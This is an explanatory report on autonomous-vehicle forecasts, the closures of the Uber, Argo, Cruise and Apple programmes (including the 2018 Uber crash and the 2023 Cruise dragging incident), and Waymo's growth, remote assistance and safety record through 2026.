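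The waiting lists lasted longer. According to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), a series of short notices, anyone in Dallas could hail a car from 4 August. Waymo dropped the waiting list in Houston on 20 August and in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa on 14 October. With Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, that makes ten cities open to everyone by mid-October at the latest, about nine months after Christiano's median. Austin and Atlanta are arguable, because riders there book through Uber and can ask for a Waymo but may get a human driver.

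Christiano also gave a median of three and a half years, or about January 2027, for a harder version in which the cars could handle more than half of the commutes within each city. Waymo's city counts are not enough to judge this forecast, because they do not include how much of each city the cars cover or how often bad weather stops them.

### Brooks's predictions of January 2018

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a list of dated predictions and promised to score them every year until 2050. For most events, he gave a year before which they would not happen. Many readers thought he was very pessimistic. In his January 2026 scorecard, he concluded that the predictions had held up well and that, if anything, he had been a little too optimistic. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), Brooks settled several more of them early.

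| Event | Not before | What happened | Brooks's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened in part of the Phoenix area in 2020 | Has not happened, because remote staff help the cars |
| Such taxis in ten major US cities, using cars that people drive at other times | 2025 | Waymo reached ten areas in February 2026, with cars used only as taxis | Unlikely before 2050 in that form |
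| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo served 14 cities in September 2026 | Correct, even counting services with remote help |
| Taxis in a major US city that pick up and drop off anywhere in their area | 2032 | Waymo opened in San Francisco in 2024 | Looks like it, eight years early, but remote staff help the cars |
| A major city closes a sizeable area to human drivers | 2027, but by 2031 | No city has done so | Safe on the first date, in "grave danger" on the second |

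Brooks's date for ten cities was very good. At a time when Musk was promising complete autonomy almost immediately, Brooks named 2025 as the earliest possible year, and Waymo reached ten cities in February 2026. His prediction for 50 cities also looks likely to hold, since Waymo would have to more than triple its total by the end of 2027 to prove it wrong. But Brooks understated Waymo's progress in the summer of 2026, when he wrote that he still expected it to reach ten cities that year, although it had done so in February.

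Some of Brooks's success comes from the form of his predictions. "Not before 2028" is wrong only if the event happens sooner, so a forecaster who gives only earliest dates can score well by being pessimistic. Brooks did sometimes add a latest date, and he admits that his latest date for closing city streets to human drivers will probably be missed.

Brooks has also judged his predictions by two standards. For his prediction about 50 cities, he agreed to count services in which remote staff can step in, which made the prediction easier to refute. By that standard, taxis that stop anywhere arrived eight years sooner than he predicted, unless having to walk from the drop-off point disqualifies a service. Brooks, who took about two dozen Waymo rides in San Francisco in 2025, complains that the car chooses where to pick him up and rarely stops at his house. He is right that companies once promised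 cars that needed no help, but a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat reached an ordinary city street much sooner than he expected.

### Was everyone too optimistic?

In about 2016, virtually every major carmaker and technology company predicted widespread deployment of self-driving cars by 2020, according to Steven Shladover's Scientific American article *‘Self-Driving’ Cars Begin to Emerge from a Cloud of Hype*. Shladover is an engineer who helped to found a research programme on automated transport at the University of California, Berkeley.

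Yet in October 2015 Fortune had reported that most car executives expected a commercial autonomous car to be a decade or more away, which was a good forecast. Both accounts may be accurate, because the industry changed quickly in between. After General Motors and Uber bought self-driving start-ups in 2016, a carmaker that hadn't announced a date risked looking left behind, so some executives may have changed their forecasts without learning anything new about the technology.

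Researchers were less hopeful, as far as their views were recorded. Reason quotes Bob Poole, a transport analyst at the think tank that publishes it, who said that people at Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and MIT considered the problem much harder than Musk made out. Most of the people Christiano asked in technology and academia also thought that even odds on ten cities by 2023 were too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars told him that it seemed crazy. Three people is a tiny sample, and he was recalling conversations from years before. But about a dozen people accepted his bets at even odds, which they had no reason to do unless they thought he would probably lose.

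Published studies did not agree on any date. IEEE Spectrum described a review of forecasts for shared self-driving vehicles by Emmanouil Chaniotakis of University College London and two researchers in Munich. One study projected that such vehicles would cover 20 percent of all miles driven in 2040, and another projected 70 percent by 2035. These were mostly models of how travellers would behave once the cars existed, so they offer little evidence of when engineers expected to have them working.

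From 2018 the heads of the biggest programmes grew more cautious too. Shladover writes that the chief executives of Waymo, General Motors, Ford and Aurora began saying publicly that the cars would arrive gradually, starting in small areas under easy conditions. In a lecture after founding Aurora, Urmson said he expected services in certain communities within five years, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *When Will the Driverless Car Arrive?*.

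Forecasts could also be too cautious. About a year after Waymo opened in Phoenix, Shladover expected driverless vehicles to appear first as trucks on quiet highways and as small delivery vehicles. He thought taxis would be harder because they do most of their business on crowded city streets, and that expanding them to anything like the whole country would take decades at the pace of the time. Five years later Waymo was running taxis in 15 cities. Nationwide service is still a long way off, so his forecast of decades may yet prove right.

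### Why name an early date?

The clearest motive for promising early dates is the share price, and the best evidence comes from Tesla. DSHR's Blog (2025) quotes an analysis which found that the business that earned 75 percent of Tesla's gross profit might justify only about 15 percent of its share price. Much of the rest depended on self-driving. The bank RBC Capital attributed $181 of its target price per share, or 59 percent, to robotaxis and another $53 to sales of the Full Self-Driving software. About three-quarters of the target therefore came from businesses that earned almost nothing at the time. Because so much of the price rested on revenue 10 to 15 years away, a later date would cost shareholders a great deal. Musk made his 2019 robotaxi forecast to investors.

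Early dates also helped to sell cars. Brooks says many buyers paid in advance for Tesla's software because they expected to send their cars out as taxis soon. Luminar had a similar but smaller interest in an early date when Russell forecast self-driving Volvos, because it was to supply the lidar and Volvo was one of its investors.

The evidence that companies used dates to recruit people is weaker. Nissan's press release named its university partners and invited other institutions and start-ups to join them, and a firm date would have made that invitation more attractive. Urmson's remark about his son may have motivated his existing engineers more than it attracted new ones.

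Investors did not need to believe the promised dates to invest, so the investment is not proof that they did. Christiano points out that even a modest chance of success could justify the valuations. Leaving aside the cost of waiting, a one-in-five chance of a business worth $500 billion is worth $100 billion today, and an investor could pay that while thinking they would probably lose the money.

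The forecasters may have been sincere even though they missed their dates. Christiano had only his own money at stake and had spent 10 to 20 hours on the question, yet he still missed by about three years. He lowered his odds as the evidence came in, from 60 percent in 2016 to below 50 percent by 2018. Over almost the same period, Musk moved his date from 2017 to 2020 and told investors he was very confident of the new date.

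## What did the money buy at the programmes that closed?

Four of the biggest spenders on self-driving cars have given up their programmes: Uber in 2020, Argo AI in 2022, and Apple and Cruise in 2024. Uber, Argo and Cruise alone took in about $16 billion, between a fifth and two-fifths of the estimated spending on the driving problem up to 2025. Of the four, only Cruise carried the public in cars with nobody at the wheel.

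### Uber

Uber set up its self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, in Pittsburgh in 2015. The unit spent around $2.5 billion over five years, according to a report by The Information quoted in Slashdot's *How Uber Wasted $2.5 Billion on Self-Driving Cars* (2020). By March 2018 the unit had more than 1,000 staff at five sites. The site in Tempe, Arizona, had 40 test cars and 254 safety drivers.

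Uber's self-driving unit never ran its cars on public roads without a safety driver. It came closest to running a service when it gave free rides in its test cars, but it stopped the rides in November 2017 to concentrate on development.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of the Tempe cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crossing. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The table is based on the log in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

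| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classed her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | The software reclassed her as an unknown object and assumed that she was not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | It switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | It classed her as a bicycle, first as stationary and then as travelling along the next lane |
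| 1.5 | It classed her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | It classed her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, recognised an emergency and held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The safety driver took the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop. She was about 107 metres away, and at that speed a car braking as hard as Uber's software allowed needs roughly 40 metres. The software failed to predict where she was going. Every time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. The designers had also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and the system never classed her as a pedestrian.

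Two other design choices removed the remaining protection. To prevent false alarms from making the car brake violently, Uber made the software wait a second before reacting to an emergency. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the car would slow only gently and leave the rest to the safety driver. Uber also had the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with that braking switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

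The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. She had looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving. The agency also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its safety drivers, and to a lesser degree Herzberg's own crossing and Arizona's lax oversight. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that Uber "did not make safety the top priority", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

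Some of these weaknesses came from growing quickly. Until the autumn of 2017 Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person, and said this let it run more cars. The unit had more than a thousand staff but no safety division, and its head of operations was also its safety manager.

Uber also had plenty of driving data. Its cars had driven the route past the crash site about 50,000 times, or about 560,000 miles if every run covered the full 11.2-mile loop. Safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. The software still wasn't designed to account for such people, because nobody had changed the design in response to those encounters. Once Uber looked for the fault, it fixed it within months. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the September 2018 version recognised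 Herzberg at 88 metres and braked in time.

Uber stopped all road tests after the crash and resumed them in December 2018, with two people in each car again. Almost a year later it was still testing only on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, at up to 25 mph.

Uber probably spent much of the $2.5 billion after the year of the crash, since its stock-market filing showed only $1.07 billion of research costs up to the end of 2018. In September 2020 a manager in the unit told Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, in an email that the car "struggles with simple routes and simple maneuvers". According to the passage on Slashdot, it could not go more than half a mile without having a problem. The passage does not define a problem, so the figure can't be compared with other companies' disengagement rates. Thuan Pham, Uber's former chief technology officer, said he had also repeatedly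 asked Khosrowshahi whether the unit was making real progress.

In December 2020 Uber gave its self-driving unit to Aurora, the company run by Chris Urmson, and invested $400 million in Aurora. In return it received a large stake in the company, but no cash. Aurora began driverless truck deliveries in Texas in May 2025, according to ITS International. Because Aurora had been developing its own system since 2017, it is unclear how much Uber's engineers contributed to those trucks.

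### Argo AI

Bryan Salesky, formerly of Google's project, and Peter Rander, formerly of Uber, founded Argo AI in late 2016. Ford committed $1 billion to it in February 2017. In 2020 Volkswagen added $1 billion in cash and its own self-driving unit, valued at $1.6 billion (Naughton and Raymunt, 2022, *Ford and Volkswagen pull the plug on robocar unit Argo AI*). The two companies' commitments totalled $3.6 billion. By July 2022 Argo employed more than 2,000 people.

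Argo got much further than Uber. In May 2022 it began running cars through busy parts of Miami and Austin in the daytime with nobody at the wheel. Argo AI (2022) said its cars met pedestrians walking outside the designated areas on 95 percent of their trips for the ride-hailing firm Lyft in Miami Beach. Uber's software had failed to handle that situation.

Argo's driverless cars carried only its own employees (Claims Journal, 2022), and its work for Lyft and Walmart still used safety drivers (KJRH, 2022). The announcement gave no mileage or failure rate, so it is not enough to judge how close Argo was to running a taxi service.

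Ford announced the closure five months later, on 26 October 2022, and its executives explained it to financial analysts that day (Ford, *Earnings Call Transcript*, 2022). The chief executive, Jim Farley, said that companies had invested more than $100 billion in Level 4 and that nobody had yet found a profitable business model at scale. John Lawler, the finance chief, thought profitable Level 4 services at scale were more than five years away. Ford could sell driver assistance to millions of its existing customers and expected a return from it much sooner.

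Ford had $32 billion in cash and could have afforded to continue Argo, the 2,000-person programme it was closing. Doug Field, Ford's head of advanced technology, told analysts that the real limit was talent, or "how many of the world's best people can you get on a problem", and he wanted Argo's engineers to work on driver assistance instead. His remark implies that a bigger budget would not have shortened the wait by much.

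Executives have good reason to describe a retreat as a choice, and other evidence suggests that Ford had few alternatives to paying for everything itself. Argo had looked for new investors and found none. Aurora's shares had fallen by about 80 percent that year, which made a stock-market listing unattractive. When an analyst on the call said he had thought Argo might not be far behind its rivals, Farley replied that Argo's position had mattered less than Ford's growing confidence in its own software and engineers. Volkswagen withdrew because Ford did, according to people familiar with the matter.

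Ford recorded a $2.7 billion loss on its stake in Argo. This was the drop in the stake's value in Ford's accounts, not the amount Argo spent. Several hundred of Argo's engineers moved to Ford to improve BlueCruise, a Level 2 system for motorways that Ford hoped to develop into Level 3. Volkswagen offered jobs to some of the others, and the rest were laid off.

Four years later, Ford's forecast looks half right. Driverless taxis have spread faster than its executives' tone suggested, but Lawler was talking about profit, and the Alphabet division that includes Waymo is still losing a lot of money.

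### Cruise

General Motors bought Cruise in 2016, three years after the startup was founded in San Francisco. The Information put the price at $581 million. The more commonly cited figure of $1 billion probably includes payments that depended on later results or on staff staying.

More than $10 billion had gone into Cruise by the time GM gave up on robotaxis, according to *GM to Stop Robotaxi Development Work and Focus on Super Cruise* (Rivard, 2024). That total is plausible given GM's annual report for 2024, which shows that Cruise lost $1.9 billion in 2022, $2.7 billion in 2023 and $1.7 billion in 2024, excluding restructuring and other exceptional costs. Including those costs, Cruise's operating losses were $3.5 billion in 2023 and $3.0 billion in 2024, according to GM (2025). Even the lower figure for 2023 works out at $7.4 million a day. Cruise's reported revenue that year was $102 million,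 but GM reclassified most of it as interest and other non-operating income, so fares can have contributed very little.

The money produced better driving. In 2018 The Information reported that Cruise's test cars swerved, hesitated and sometimes stopped for a roadside bush. They worked mainly in about 20 square miles of San Francisco and avoided a list of difficult junctions and streets. Detours made some trips 10 to 20 minutes longer than with a human driver, so some employees declined the free rides. Before a demonstration for journalists, Cruise trimmed at least one bush so that the cars would not swerve to avoid it.

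GM was then aiming to launch a large taxi service in dense cities in 2019. Someone with direct knowledge of the technology thought wide use in major cities was probably a decade away. Cruise missed GM's date, but it began a driverless service in San Francisco in September 2021 and started charging for rides in June 2022.

Cruise then expanded quickly. By September 2022, three months after its first fares, it had permits for a driverless service in Phoenix and was preparing one in Austin. It also looked into Nashville, Japan and Dubai. GM told investors that Cruise wanted to offer its service "as soon as possible", though it said the pace would depend on safety. Waymo, by contrast, waited about four years between its public launches in Phoenix and San Francisco.

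#### The accident of October 2023

At about 9.30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan struck a woman who was crossing a San Francisco junction against the lights. The impact threw her into the next lane, where a driverless Cruise car also hit her, and the Nissan's driver fled.

The Cruise car then made the accident worse. According to Cruise, the software wrongly classified the frontal collision as a side collision. In response, the car tried to pull over and dragged the woman about 20 feet underneath it. A human driver who had just hit someone would very probably have stopped at once. Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian before this accident. Few test programmes would have included a person thrown under the car by another vehicle.

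Cruise's handling of the accident hurt the company more than the software fault did. Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and Cruise (2024) published the firm's report in a filing to a California regulator. More than 100 employees, including some who briefed officials, knew about the dragging before Cruise's meetings with them on 3 October. At its meetings with the mayor's office, the federal road-safety regulator and California's Department of Motor Vehicles, Cruise played or tried to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging. Its staff did not mention the dragging, assuming that officials would notice it and ask. In three of the day's meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly.

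Cruise told journalists even less. It was anxious to correct reports that its car had caused the accident, so it showed journalists a clip that ended just before the car hit the woman. It did not correct that account after the full video became available. On 24 October the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars in California. The department said it had learned from another agency that the car had dragged the woman.

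Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead them. That finding deserves some caution, because the firm did not interview the regulators and could not establish for certain which video the department saw. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, pointed out that the firm's clients were Cruise and GM and that the report did not cover GM's internal discussions. According to the report, on the night of the accident Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, cut a four-second clip that showed only the Nissan hitting the woman, and the head of government affairs suggested showing it to regulators first. The firm found no evidence that anyone did so. By December 2024 Cruise had agreed to pay a $500,000 fine for lying about the dragging, according to a headline on 6abc's *GM to retreat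 from robotaxis* (2024).

Cruise replaced its senior managers and laid off a large part of its staff in December 2023. GM kept funding it for another year, at a lower rate. On 10 December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business (GM, 2024). It expected to save more than $1 billion a year.

GM merged Cruise's engineers into its own teams to work on Super Cruise, a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to watch the road. Fortune (2025) reported that GM expected Super Cruise to bring in about $2 billion a year within five years. GM still described this work as a path to fully autonomous personal cars, but no longer gave a date.

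### Apple

Outsiders know little about Apple's programme, because the company never announced a car. Apple started work in about 2014 and gave up in early 2024. The press reported at the time that the programme had cost about $10 billion, which Apple has not confirmed. Many of the staff would reportedly move to its generative AI work. A cost of that size is plausible, since The Information had already listed Apple among the largest spenders up to early 2020.

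Apple tested cars with safety drivers in California, but it never offered the public a ride or sold a vehicle. Without its internal results, outsiders cannot tell whether the software drove badly or Apple decided that cars were a poor business. Lack of money was not the obstacle, since Apple was among the richest companies in the world throughout the project's ten years.

### Bad technology, lost patience or one accident?

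| Programme | Years | Money | Furthest point | What ended it | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | 2015–2020 | About $2.5bn | Tests and free rides with safety drivers | Poor progress and high costs, after a fatal crash | Aurora took over the unit |
| Argo AI | 2016–2022 | $3.6bn committed, including a unit worth $1.6bn | Driverless cars in two cities, for employees only | Ford saw no profit for at least five years | Several hundred engineers moved to Ford's driver assistance |
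| Cruise | 2016–2024 under GM | More than $10bn | A paid driverless taxi service in San Francisco | Cost and competition, after it lost its California permit | Engineers moved to GM's driver assistance |
| Apple | About 2014–2024 | Reportedly about $10bn | Tests with safety drivers | Unknown | Many staff reportedly moved to generative AI |

Uber's programme is the clearest technical failure. The Tempe crash took its cars off the road for nine months and restricted them for much longer, which must have slowed development. But Uber kept funding the programme for more than two years after the crash, and by 2020 its own managers were complaining about how badly the car drove.

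Ford closed Argo just after its cars began driving without safety drivers. Nothing suggests that an accident or a technical setback prompted the decision. Argo's owners had lost patience, and Ford preferred a nearer profit to a distant and uncertain one.

Cruise is the closest example of a programme stopped by one accident, though the accident was not the only cause. The Department of Motor Vehicles objected most to what Cruise had failed to disclose, so full disclosure on the first day might have saved the permit, or at least shortened the suspension. GM gave up fourteen months later, citing financial reasons. Cruise's annual loss had already grown by more than 40 percent between 2022 and 2023. GM might have stopped funding losses on that scale even without the accident, though a working service in San Francisco would have made them easier to justify.

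All four programmes could buy the parts of the work that scale with money, such as cars, sensors, safety drivers and test miles. Uber added these faster than it could learn from them. Its engineers missed a flaw during half a million miles of driving on one route, then corrected it within months once a death had made them look for it. Argo spent its money more productively, but its owners wanted a return sooner than the technology could provide one. After they closed it, the engineers who stayed on moved to systems that need a driver, so most of what Argo had learned about driverless operation was no longer of immediate use.

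Fast expansion made Cruise more vulnerable to a single failure. A fleet that drives twice as many miles a day will, on average, meet a given rare situation in half the time, so engineers learn of faults sooner. But because every car runs much the same software, one serious failure casts doubt on the whole fleet, and a regulator can take all of it off the road at once. Cruise was planning services in several more cities before it had learned how to report a serious injury in its first city.

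## How did Waymo get from a test drive to a public driverless service?

Waymo took eleven years to get from its first test drives to a driverless taxi service open to the public. It took another four years before everyone in San Francisco could use one. Waymo then expanded faster, growing from three metropolitan areas to 15 between the start of 2025 and November 2026.

| Year | Step | Who was in the car | Wait since the previous step |
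|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Google starts the project | A safety driver | |
| 2010 | The cars complete ten set routes in California | A safety driver | 1 year |
| 2015 | First ride on public roads with nobody at the wheel, in Austin | One passenger | 5 years |
| 2018 | Paid taxi service near Phoenix | Passengers, usually with a safety driver | 3 years |
| 2020 | Driverless rides for the public near Phoenix | Passengers only | 2 years |
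| 2024 | Driverless rides for everyone in San Francisco | Passengers only | 4 years |
| 2025 | Austin and Atlanta bring the total to five areas | Passengers only | 1 year |
| 2026 | Ten areas in February, 14 in September | Passengers only | 1 year |

### From ten routes to an empty driver's seat

In 2009 Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, set the project two targets. The cars had to drive 100,000 miles on public roads and to complete ten Californian routes of about 100 miles each without the safety driver stepping in. The team finished the ten routes in 2010, but it could retry a route until the car completed it without intervention. Like the DARPA races, the test therefore gave little evidence of how often the car would fail.

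Google then considered selling a system that would drive on motorways while a person supervised. It lent cars to employees for their commutes and found that the employees soon stopped watching the road. Google dropped the idea and decided to build a car that needed no driver, which meant giving up the safety driver who had caught the software's mistakes in every test so far.

By 2014 journalists could ride around Google's home town of Mountain View without seeing a serious mistake. But the company's reports to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) show why it kept its safety drivers. Between September 2014 and November 2015 its cars drove 424,331 miles on the state's public roads and had 341 reportable disengagements, about one every 1,240 miles. A visitor on a five-mile demonstration had roughly a 1 in 250 chance of seeing one. At the same rate per mile, the cars Waymo ran in California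 in the summer of 2026 would have had about 290 disengagements a day.

In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin in a small Google prototype that had no steering wheel or pedals. It was a single, carefully prepared trip, and the car could not go faster than 25 mph. The public could not take such a ride for another five years.

Much of Waymo's work in those years was on hardware and testing. It designed its own lidars and fitted them to Chrysler minivans. In 2017 it began testing the minivans with nobody in the driver's seat in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix with wide streets and little rain. Waymo opened a paid service there in December 2018, but most cars still had a safety driver. It removed the safety drivers from the public service in October 2020.

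Before Waymo could remove the safety drivers, it needed evidence that the cars would cope without them, and ordinary test miles contain few dangerous moments. Waymo (2023) describes how engineers created more by reconstructing fatal crashes to examine how the software would have behaved, and by testing how well it avoided collisions. In February 2023, fourteen years after the project began, the company reported its first million miles without a human driver. The cars had two collisions in those miles serious enough to report to the police.

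### San Francisco and the expansion

San Francisco has steeper hills, denser traffic and far more pedestrians than Chandler. Waymo used electric Jaguars there, with its new fifth-generation sensors. It had to map the streets, test with safety drivers, and then carry its own employees without them before opening the service to the public.

Waymo needed more permits in California than in Arizona. The California DMV decides whether a driverless car may use the roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it may carry passengers and charge them. In August 2023 the CPUC allowed Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Waymo dropped its waiting list in the city in June 2024.

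Waymo has expanded its service area in much the same way since then. Brooks, who lives in San Francisco, watched it spread down the peninsula in 2025. The company first opened a separate area around Palo Alto, while cars with people at the wheel drove the roads in between. By November it had announced driverless operation along the whole corridor to San Jose, an area of 260 square miles. Freeways and airports came later and in smaller steps. Only customers who had signed up for freeway rides could take them, and at San Francisco airport the cars still had a person in the front seat.

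Waymo expanded much faster once its system was good enough to copy. Weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo's cars had driven about 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026 and 270 million by the end of June, a rate of more than a million miles every two days.

Waymo is also changing its vehicle again, this time to the Ojai, an electric van developed with the Chinese carmaker Geely. The van carries the sixth generation of Waymo's sensors and software. ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026) reported about 300 Ojais in service in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco in August 2026.

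Waymo is at an earlier stage abroad. In August 2026 it announced plans to launch in Germany, starting by mapping a city's streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). Waymo also plans a service in London, but Uber and the British company Wayve started there first. They opened their service to customers in September 2026 with a driver on board each taxi, according to Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026).

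### The service in late 2026

Waymo does not regularly publish its fleet size by city. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) cites a Bloomberg breakdown that puts the total at 3,800 or more at the start of September. Brooks quotes August 2025 estimates from a website that collected Waymo's public statements.

| Area | Cars, August 2025 (Brooks) | Cars, September 2026 (Herger) | Square miles served, September 2026 (Herger) | Driverless miles to March 2026 (Waymo) |
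|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 800 | Over 1,200 | Over 330 | 67.1 million |
| Los Angeles | 500 | Over 900 | Over 120 | 51.8 million |
| Phoenix | 400 | Over 500 | 350 | 80.6 million |
| Austin | 100 | Over 300 | 150 | 15.8 million |
| Atlanta | 36 | Over 200 | Over 100 | 5.4 million |
| Nine newer areas | 0 | Over 500 | About 540 | Not published |

Waymo's fleet roughly doubled in a year. Most of the new cars went to the five areas that Waymo already served, and the nine newer areas together had well under a fifth of the fleet. In late October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*), bringing the total to more than 1,800 square miles.

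The best count of the fleet comes from a November safety recall of 4,488 vehicles, apparently all of Waymo's driverless cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A June recall covered 3,871 vehicles but included only cars with the fifth-generation system, so the difference between the two counts overstates the fleet's growth.

Waymo's ride figures are most reliable in California, because the company has to report them to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) every quarter. The website Robotaxi Tracker compiles the filings, and Hubbard (2026) analysed those for July to September 2026 in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

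| CPUC figures for California | Amount |
|---|---|
| Driverless rides in September | 1,528,823 |
| Driverless rides, July to September | 4.08 million |
| Miles driven, July to September | 33.3 million |
| Share of miles with no rider on board | 47.9% |
| Average ride with a passenger | 4.25 miles |
| Stops for remote assistance | 161,824, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles |
| Collisions, including the slightest contact | 201, or 6.0 per million miles |

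September was Waymo's busiest month in the state, with 50 percent more rides than a year earlier. But growth has slowed. September's weekly average of about 357,000 rides was only 8 percent above the previous peak, in April.

No regulator publishes a national total of rides. Herger's estimate of 4 million a month is almost certainly too high, because it assumes 1.4 million a month in the Bay Area alone. All of California, including Los Angeles, averaged less than that in July and August. California has a little over half of Waymo's cars, so if cars elsewhere were as busy, the national total in September would have been about 2.7 million rides, though cars in newer cities are probably less busy.

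The share of miles without a rider rose from 41.1 percent in the second quarter to 47.9 percent in the third. Some empty driving is unavoidable, since a taxi has to reach its next customer and return to a depot to charge, but miles with no ride assigned rose by half. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was preparing to open new territory. The filings don't show which explanation is right. In August the CPUC had given Waymo permission to enter San Diego and Sacramento and to cover more of Los Angeles and the Bay Area (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*).

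### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut began in San Francisco in the late morning and spread across large parts of the city by nightfall. It knocked out many traffic lights, and stationary Waymos soon blocked busy junctions.

In California, drivers must treat a junction with dead traffic lights as an all-way stop. Waymo had programmed its cars to do this, but in some cases a car would also "request a confirmation check" from staff before going ahead. In a statement that Brooks quotes, the company said its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and the waiting cars held up traffic. Waymo suspended the service and sent the cars back to their depots in stages.

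The third-quarter figures for 2026 work out to a modest rate of about 73 remote-assistance stops an hour across California. On an ordinary day, those requests come from cars in different places with unrelated problems, so they rarely arrive all at once. But a power cut gives hundreds of cars the same problem in the same hour. If one in five of those 7,000 crossings had prompted a request, staff would have had 1,400 extra requests, mostly within an afternoon and evening.

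Waymo said it introduced the checks out of caution when its fleet was small. It promised an update that would alert cars to a power cut so they could proceed more decisively. Brooks compares the checks to a debugging feature that engineers would normally have made unnecessary before putting so many cars on the road. Removing them prevents the queue, but Waymo must then rely on the software at junctions where it previously wanted a person to look.

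### Does remote help mean the cars are not self-driving?

Brooks argues that a car that relies on remote human help does not meet SAE Level 4. He also complains that the companies do not advertise how often their cars get help, and he repeats a common belief that they get it every few miles.

Brooks thinks he saw a Waymo get remote help outside his house, on a steep San Francisco street where a delivery truck had stopped with a nine-foot load sticking out behind it. The Waymo, which was empty, came down the hill and tried to squeeze past. Brooks walked at the car until it backed away, but it tried twice more. After a long pause, it turned round and left. He inferred that a member of staff had finally looked through its cameras and told it where to go. He says any human driver would have worked out that the truck would eventually leave uphill, and would have turned round.

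The cars need physical help as well as advice, so Waymo pays people about $20 through an app called Honk to do small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

Waymo replies that its remote staff advise the car and do not drive it. They answer questions or suggest a path, and the software still controls the steering and brakes and can reject the suggestion. The 2021 edition of SAE's standard makes the same distinction between remote assistance, which a Level 4 car may receive, and remote driving, in which a person operates the car from a distance. Brooks himself accepts that giving a car high-level commands is different from driving it.

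The CPUC figures also suggest that Waymo's cars get help much less often than every few miles. They show one stop per 206 miles, or about 4 per 100 rides. A count of stops would miss any advice the cars receive without stopping, so the true rate of help could be higher.

A safety driver has to react within a second or two to prevent a crash. Waymo's remote staff, watching through cameras, could not reliably do that, so the software has to avoid collisions by itself. During the power cut, when help came too late, the cars blocked the road but did not start crashing.

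Remote help also costs little compared with a driver. Assuming that each stop takes five minutes of a helper's time, the average is 12 seconds per ride. Waymo must also pay for enough spare staff to cope with emergencies. Brooks doubts that any such system would keep working in an earthquake, when the mobile network might fail and the helpers would have their own families to look after. He also objects that Waymo's response to the power cut included more training for police and firefighters, who would then have to deal with stranded cars during a disaster.

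### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo's latest safety analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. For each area, Waymo compared the crashes its cars had, whoever was at fault, with an estimate of how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance. It found 82 percent fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95 percent fewer that caused serious injury or death.

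The first result is based on a large number of crashes. Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That implies about 185 crashes for Waymo, or 0.7 per million miles, and about 1,026 for human drivers, or 3.8 per million miles.

The second result is less precise. In the previous analysis, which covered 220 million miles, a 94 percent reduction meant 47 fewer serious crashes, or about three for Waymo where human drivers would have had about 50. With so few crashes, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 82 to 99 percent. Fatal crashes are too rare for a useful comparison. American drivers have a little more than one per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to have only about three in 270 million miles.

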